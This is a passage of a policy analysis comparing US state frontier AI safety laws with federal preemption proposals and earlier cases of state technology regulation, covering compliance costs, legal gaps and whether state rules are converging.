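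State officials answer that a ban on state law without a federal replacement leaves residents unprotected, an argument the attorneys general made against the moratorium. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, opposes preemption and wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Carson objected that the June draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling" while the technology was still changing fast.

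States have at least corrected their AI laws quickly. New York replaced the text of its frontier law three months after the governor signed it, and Colorado repealed its rules before they took effect. Congress took much longer to change the 2018 hemp definition. But a federal minimum standard that states may exceed would not solve the problem Ball raises, because the strictest state could still set the rule for everyone.

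Some safety groups would accept a national standard if it were strong enough. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to doing that than the moratorium did. Its written duties are stricter than the states' in most respects, so the main doubts are about its gaps and enforcement. A new under secretary of commerce, chosen by the secretary, would write the rules and license the assessors, and the current administration favors "minimally burdensome" regulation. If those officials did little, states could sue to enforce the federal duties but could not add their own.

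OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). These positions are compatible, since a company can support a good state law and still prefer one federal law to three state laws. Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, defended it on different grounds, arguing that its spending thresholds spare startups from federal paperwork.

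### How Congress preempted earlier technology laws

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied when Congress has overridden state laws on new technologies. They found that it did so mainly to stop conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain a single outlier state, or to use federal expertise. Congress usually replaced state rules with a federal one and seldom took over a whole policy area.

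Car emissions rules show how an industry can move from opposing regulation to asking for national standards. California issued the country's first limits in the early 1960s to reduce smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to copy. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules, having found that they could accept two standards but not more. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state limits in 1967, but let California apply for waivers.

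In a similar dispute in the late 1980s, food manufacturers lobbied for preemption as many states considered nutrition labels. State leaders feared that weak federal rules and distant enforcement would leave consumers worse off, and President George H.W. Bush's administration was also skeptical at first. Congress settled the dispute with tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act gives state attorneys general a similar role.

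Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food is the clearest case of a single state's law provoking Congress to act. When it took effect in 2016, no other state had such a requirement in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would start once enough other states acted, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Most experts also thought the food posed no additional risk, so critics could reasonably argue that the labels would mislead people. Congress replaced Vermont's rule with a far weaker one.

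The 2025 moratorium included no federal rule to replace state laws, so its failure is consistent with this history. But a federal replacement may still be weak. Congress gave food companies a weaker labeling requirement than Vermont's, and in 1978 it barred states from regulating airline fares while also cutting back federal regulation. The study can't be used to estimate the odds that Congress will act on AI, because it mostly examines technologies on which Congress eventually acted.

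### Checking the 2025 judgments

In September 2025, before any state had a frontier law in force, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not arrived. That is still true for frontier developers. At the time, New York's bill would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of serious harm, but the final act dropped that ban and copied California's template. Judged by the number of different rules companies face, which is the standard from the emissions case, three states with one template are closer to one rule than to three.

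They also thought no outlier state was about to set national policy. They were right about Colorado, which gave up its rules before other states had copied them, but Illinois is a harder case. Its audit requirement is unique and hard to confine to one state, so it meets two of the conditions that Fu and Phillips-Robins draw from Vermont. It doesn't clearly meet the remaining condition, that the rule be a bad one. Two leading developers endorsed it, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors put an annual audit into their own bill, so it looks more like a model for federal law than a provocation.

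The judgment that states were mostly asking developers for information has held up least well. It was fair in 2025 and is still fair for California's and New York's laws, but Illinois has added mandatory auditing, and the California recommendations go much further. If California adopts them and another large state requires different tests, that will create the conflict that Fu and Phillips-Robins considered plausible but not yet real.

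Their advice on where Congress should begin has held up best. They saw the strongest case for federal regulation in model development, where national security matters and the federal government has expertise, and they suggested starting with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower safeguards. The FRONTIER Act addresses transparency and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary mentions no whistleblower protections, but the preemption clause doesn't list them either, so California's and Illinois's would probably remain.

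### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Obernolte will lose his position as chair of a House subcommittee on research and technology when Republicans lose the majority, and Trahan will join the new majority.

The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

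A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rules now has little chance before 2029, because Democratic leaders would have to bring it to a vote. A strict federal law without preemption also looks unlikely, since Trump could veto it and his administration has wanted Congress to preempt state laws. The remaining option is a trade like the one over nutrition labels, in which companies get a single national rule and Democrats get strict requirements in it.

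If Congress does nothing, all three frontier laws will be in effect from January. The companies and the White House need a new statute to change that, so Democrats can bargain slowly.

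## How well the earlier cases carry over to frontier AI

The table below compares frontier AI with the older industries on the features that shaped how state regulation worked in each.

| Case | Whom the states regulate | Can the product differ by state? | Who bears the harm | Time taken to harmonize | Main arbitrage | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money transmission | More than 700 companies | Partly | The company's customers | Five years to reach 31 states, after an earlier attempt stalled | Partnering with a bank | Made it a crime to operate without a state license |
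| Virtual currency in New York | 22 early applicants | Yes, a company can block one state | The company's customers | Few states copied the rule | Blocking New Yorkers | Left the license in place |
| Insurance | Hundreds of life insurers alone | Yes | Policyholders, and other states' guaranty funds | About three years with a firm federal deadline, often decades without | Moving liabilities to captives | Left it to the states, with occasional ultimatums |
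| Cannabis | Growers, shops and laboratories in some 40 states | It has to, because products can't cross state lines | Customers, some from neighboring states | No common standard yet | Lab shopping and hemp-derived THC | Kept a ban, and took almost seven years to close the hemp gap |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Hardly, for training and testing | Possibly people in every state | Nine months for three states | None clearly established yet | Rejected a moratorium and has passed no replacement |

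Frontier AI has far fewer regulated companies than any of the earlier cases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because Anthropic also calls itself a frontier developer in its account of how it complies with California's law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* lists five developers that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

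### What compliance costs a developer

Public estimates of what the frontier laws cost are few and weak. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate from the text of the RAISE bill how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $148 an hour, a market rate for outside cybersecurity consultants, the highest first-year estimate is about $416,000.

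The models' hour estimates were guesses based on the stricter June 2025 bill, which still included the audits and release ban that New York later dropped. On the other hand, the estimates cover compliance work and probably leave out most of the safety research that a good framework would commit a developer to.

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a similar federal duty, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups said the figure was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which would mean paying at least $1,700 for each of those 333 hours or working many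 more hours.

Rinehart used language models to estimate the burden of a single federal rule, and the estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He suspects that officials underestimate such burdens, but a language model's guess can't establish that. GAO reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018 and found large errors in both directions.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, from 2021, that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's cost. For a model that cost $1 billion, that would be $170 million, about 400 times the highest estimate for the RAISE bill. But the 2021 estimate predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence of what frontier duties would cost.

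The added cost is also smaller than the total because many developers already did much of what the laws require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, before any of the three laws took effect. The laws seem to have prompted developers to write more, but the Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

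### Duplicated costs at different sizes

If a developer had to spend the full $416,000 in each of the three states and could reuse none of its work, the second and third states would add $832,000 in the first year. This is close to a worst case, since one framework can satisfy all three laws.

Broader AI laws apply to much smaller companies. California's privacy rules, for example, make many businesses assess the risks of using personal data and let consumers opt out of automated decisions. The state's economists estimated that these two duties would cost a business up to about $40,000 in the first year. If eleven more states passed rules that cost as much, and a startup had to start over for each one, the duplication would cost up to about $440,000.

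| Company's annual revenue | Frontier paperwork in two more states ($832,000) | Privacy and automated-decision rules in eleven more states ($440,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Mostly exempt | 22% of revenue |
| $20 million | Mostly exempt | 2.2% |
| Just over $500 million | 0.17% | 0.09% |
| $10 billion | 0.008% | 0.004% |

The main cost finding from money transmission, that a fixed cost per state weighs most on startups, therefore applies to wider AI laws but hardly at all to the frontier laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, argues that the frontier template still affects startups that build on the largest models. These startups may pay slightly higher prices, but the template puts no direct duties on a company that only uses someone else's model.

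The fees in New York and Illinois could cost large developers more than the paperwork does. State regulators can spread the cost of supervising money transmitters over hundreds of companies, but if five AI developers split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million. The Illinois audits may cost even more, but nobody knows their price yet.

Evidence about developers near the thresholds is thin. National Law Review advises companies to keep checking whether their models and revenue bring them within California's law, and expects the law's definitions to expand. A developer whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million takes on most of the duties at once in the following year. If those duties cost $1 million a year, they would take about 0.2 percent of its revenue, which would give it little reason to stop growing.

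The evidence on startups under wider laws is mostly anecdotal. S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) quotes the head of a Kansas City trade group, who said that local technology executives found it hard to innovate amid so much uncertainty. She contrasted them with Garmin, which has a whole team for data privacy and AI compliance. Vague definitions add to the problem. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports a state agency's warning that a 2025 bill on automated decisions could cover Excel workbooks. These accounts make the burden on small companies plausible but do not measure it.

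### Ways around the frontier laws

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says developers might leave California if they find its law too burdensome. As with the BitLicense, moving would gain them little, because California's law is not explicitly limited to developers based there (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Similarly, whether Colorado's original AI Act applied depended on where the affected consumers and workers lived, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026).

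A developer with no operations in New York might escape that state's act by blocking users there, as several exchanges did after the BitLicense. A large developer would have more to lose than those exchanges did. If New York supplied 6 percent of its $2 billion in revenue, leaving would lose it $120 million and save less than $1 million in paperwork. A mandatory test that delayed every release by three months would be a much stronger reason to withhold a model. Blocking Californians looks less useful, because California's law has no clause limiting it to models used in the state.

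A developer could stay under the computing threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to get much of its ability with far less computing. An earlier version of New York's bill covered some distilled models, but the final act does not mention them. CSIS suggests that legislators saw the distillation rule would miss small, powerful models built in other ways. The European Union starts its heaviest duties at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model as risky. None of the three American laws lets an official designate an individual model this way.

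The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, but a company with rich investors and no products could still spend billions of dollars on training without having to publish a framework. A technology giant could fund such a company without bringing it over the $500 million threshold, because an investor that did not control the company would probably not count as an affiliate.

A developer that used its best model only for internal research would not have to publish a transparency report on it. It would still have to submit risk summaries to the state, but Morrison Foerster notes that those are confidential in Illinois. Location also matters more for internal models than for public ones. A model that a developer trained and used only in California might fall outside New York's act entirely.

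**Open release.** Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run or modify the models on their own computers. The laws still cover the original developer, but states could not impose their main penalties on most people who modify an open model, because few of them would have $500 million in revenue. A state would also struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign developer with no American business. No state could recall copies of a published model, even if it had the power to order a shutdown.

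The most serious of these gaps are internal use and low-revenue developers, because they could leave very capable models with little public oversight even if nobody tries to avoid the law. So far, large developers have behaved more like the insurers that lobbied for accreditation than like the exchanges that left New York.

Captive reinsurance suggests a risk that does not yet exist in frontier AI. Insurers could use lenient states only because stricter states recognized the results. If Illinois began accepting audits arranged under another state's rules, developers would avoid some duplication, but they could also look for the state with the least demanding auditors. A common minimum standard for auditors would need to be in place before Illinois accepted those audits.

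### Convergence or patchwork

Dean Ball's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (Hyperdimensional, January 2026) describes three ways that state laws on a subject tend to develop. Sometimes states converge on nearly identical laws. In other fields they settle on a few frameworks, and the strictest usually becomes the national standard, as with data privacy. Occasionally they produce a true patchwork of rules that fit no common pattern. Ball thought the early bills of 2026 made a true patchwork of state AI law possible and "perhaps even likely".

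So far, he has been wrong about frontier laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in California, New York and Illinois. California and Illinois also bar their cities from adding rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard", but its main example is the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a small difference compared with those among state cannabis or virtual currency rules.

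The Illinois audit fits Ball's description of the strictest framework spreading. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes a process of "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until they have created a national standard. OpenAI has an interest in that outcome because it would rather follow one rule than fifty, but its account matches what the three legislatures did.

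CSIS offers a good explanation for the convergence. The same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups advised legislators in several states and in Europe, and the bills that passed mostly required what leading developers were already doing. Bills that required more failed. If this explanation is right, the laws agree partly because they require so little, and that agreement may end if a state requires much more.

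Such a state could appear soon. A Michigan bill would define covered developers by their spending on computing instead of their revenue, require audits, and let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, also concluded that a mandatory kill switch had lost support. Five months later, California officials recommended giving the state power to order shutdowns. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, expects a version of this proposal to pass, but notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they get a two-thirds vote. So a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028.

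In April 2026, critics of federal preemption could still argue that the patchwork of state AI laws was mostly imaginary. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33, in 12 states, specifically regulated companies that develop or use AI. The rest included budgets, study commissions and limits on what individuals may do with AI.

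Hayden counted ten chatbot laws through the end of 2025, before legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 sessions. Engine counts at least a dozen more chatbot laws in 2026. The laws have little in common beyond their subject. Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm, while Maine banned therapy chatbots. According to Engine, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support.

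By contrast, few states had copied Colorado's broad law on automated decisions, the strictest of its kind, before Colorado repealed it. Ball's prediction therefore fits chatbots best. This may be partly because a company can change a chatbot's warnings, age checks or features for one state, so the strictest rule doesn't reach residents of other states and companies have less reason to adopt it everywhere. Frontier safety testing can't easily be split by state, which pushes frontier law toward a single standard even when legislatures disagree.

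Ball concluded that federal preemption has to be broad, because Congress can't displace so many kinds of law one at a time. But the variety he described comes almost entirely from laws on the uses of AI, so it is weak evidence for displacing the laws on frontier AI.

### Where the comparisons weaken

**A model is one product for the whole country.** A payments company can post a different bond in every state, so its costs add up, but one state's bond doesn't affect its business in the others. Mandatory tests in one state could delay a model's release everywhere. If ten states each required three weeks of testing, the delay would be three weeks if they all accepted the same tests, but thirty if each required its own and the tests ran one after another. Customers in the other forty states would wait too. Predictions based on the older industries may therefore underestimate the burden of a patchwork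 if states move from disclosure to mandatory testing.

**One state's leniency can harm every state.** Contaminated cannabis mostly hurts people who shop in the state that failed to catch it, but an AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon could kill people anywhere. Insurance is the closest earlier case, because an insurer's failure can burden guaranty funds in other states, though limits on those funds contain the burden in a way that nothing would contain a pandemic. A state with 5 percent of the country's population would bear about $50 million of a $1 billion disaster that affected everyone equally, so it has too little reason to pay for good supervision. A strict state can protect the others, as Illinois may do with its audits, but the others then have less reason to share the expense.

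**Expertise in frontier AI is scarce.** Forty-nine states can each employ people who can examine a payments company, but far fewer people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and AI companies compete to hire them. Lehane argues that federal experts should do highly technical reviews because they have more resources and access to classified systems. CSIS reports that federal evaluators have agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Daniel Didech, the Illinois law's lead sponsor in the state House, said "The states shouldn't be doing this," according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*.

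Private auditors don't solve the shortage. In 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warned that a lack of auditors could delay releases even for rich developers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, which supports the Illinois law, says auditors still need to improve their methods. California's designation system may help starting in 2028. States could also pool their experts, as money transmission regulators did when they examined Block. With so few developers, a single joint team might be enough.

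**The technology changes faster than model laws spread.** State regulators released the money transmission model law before ChatGPT existed, and states are still adopting it. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from a 2023 order by President Biden, and the states adopted it two or three years later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up. That is a reason to be cautious about a detailed federal law as well as fifty state ones, since Congress may take even longer to correct a mistake.

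Defenders of state legislation reply that experiments are most useful while nobody knows the right rule. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can give Congress real-world evidence, and CSIS describes the states as test beds. The failed bills already provide evidence of which duties legislators and companies will accept.

The reply is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, because the states are trying nearly the same thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53, called for states to align their standards so that developers wouldn't face a patchwork.

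Even real differences between state AI laws would be hard to study. Economists studying the BitLicense could use companies outside New York as a comparison group. The Illinois audit rule will cover all the large frontier developers, and they sell the same models in Texas as in Illinois, so researchers will have no unaffected group to compare them with. Catastrophes are also so rare that several years without one would be very weak evidence for or against any of the laws.

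States can still produce evidence about how to run oversight. From 2027, officials could compare New York's 72-hour incident reports with California's 15-day ones to see whether the faster reports contain more errors and whether they arrive in time to be useful. The Illinois audits could show what an audit costs and how often developers break their own frameworks. Congress would need to know both before it required audits nationally.
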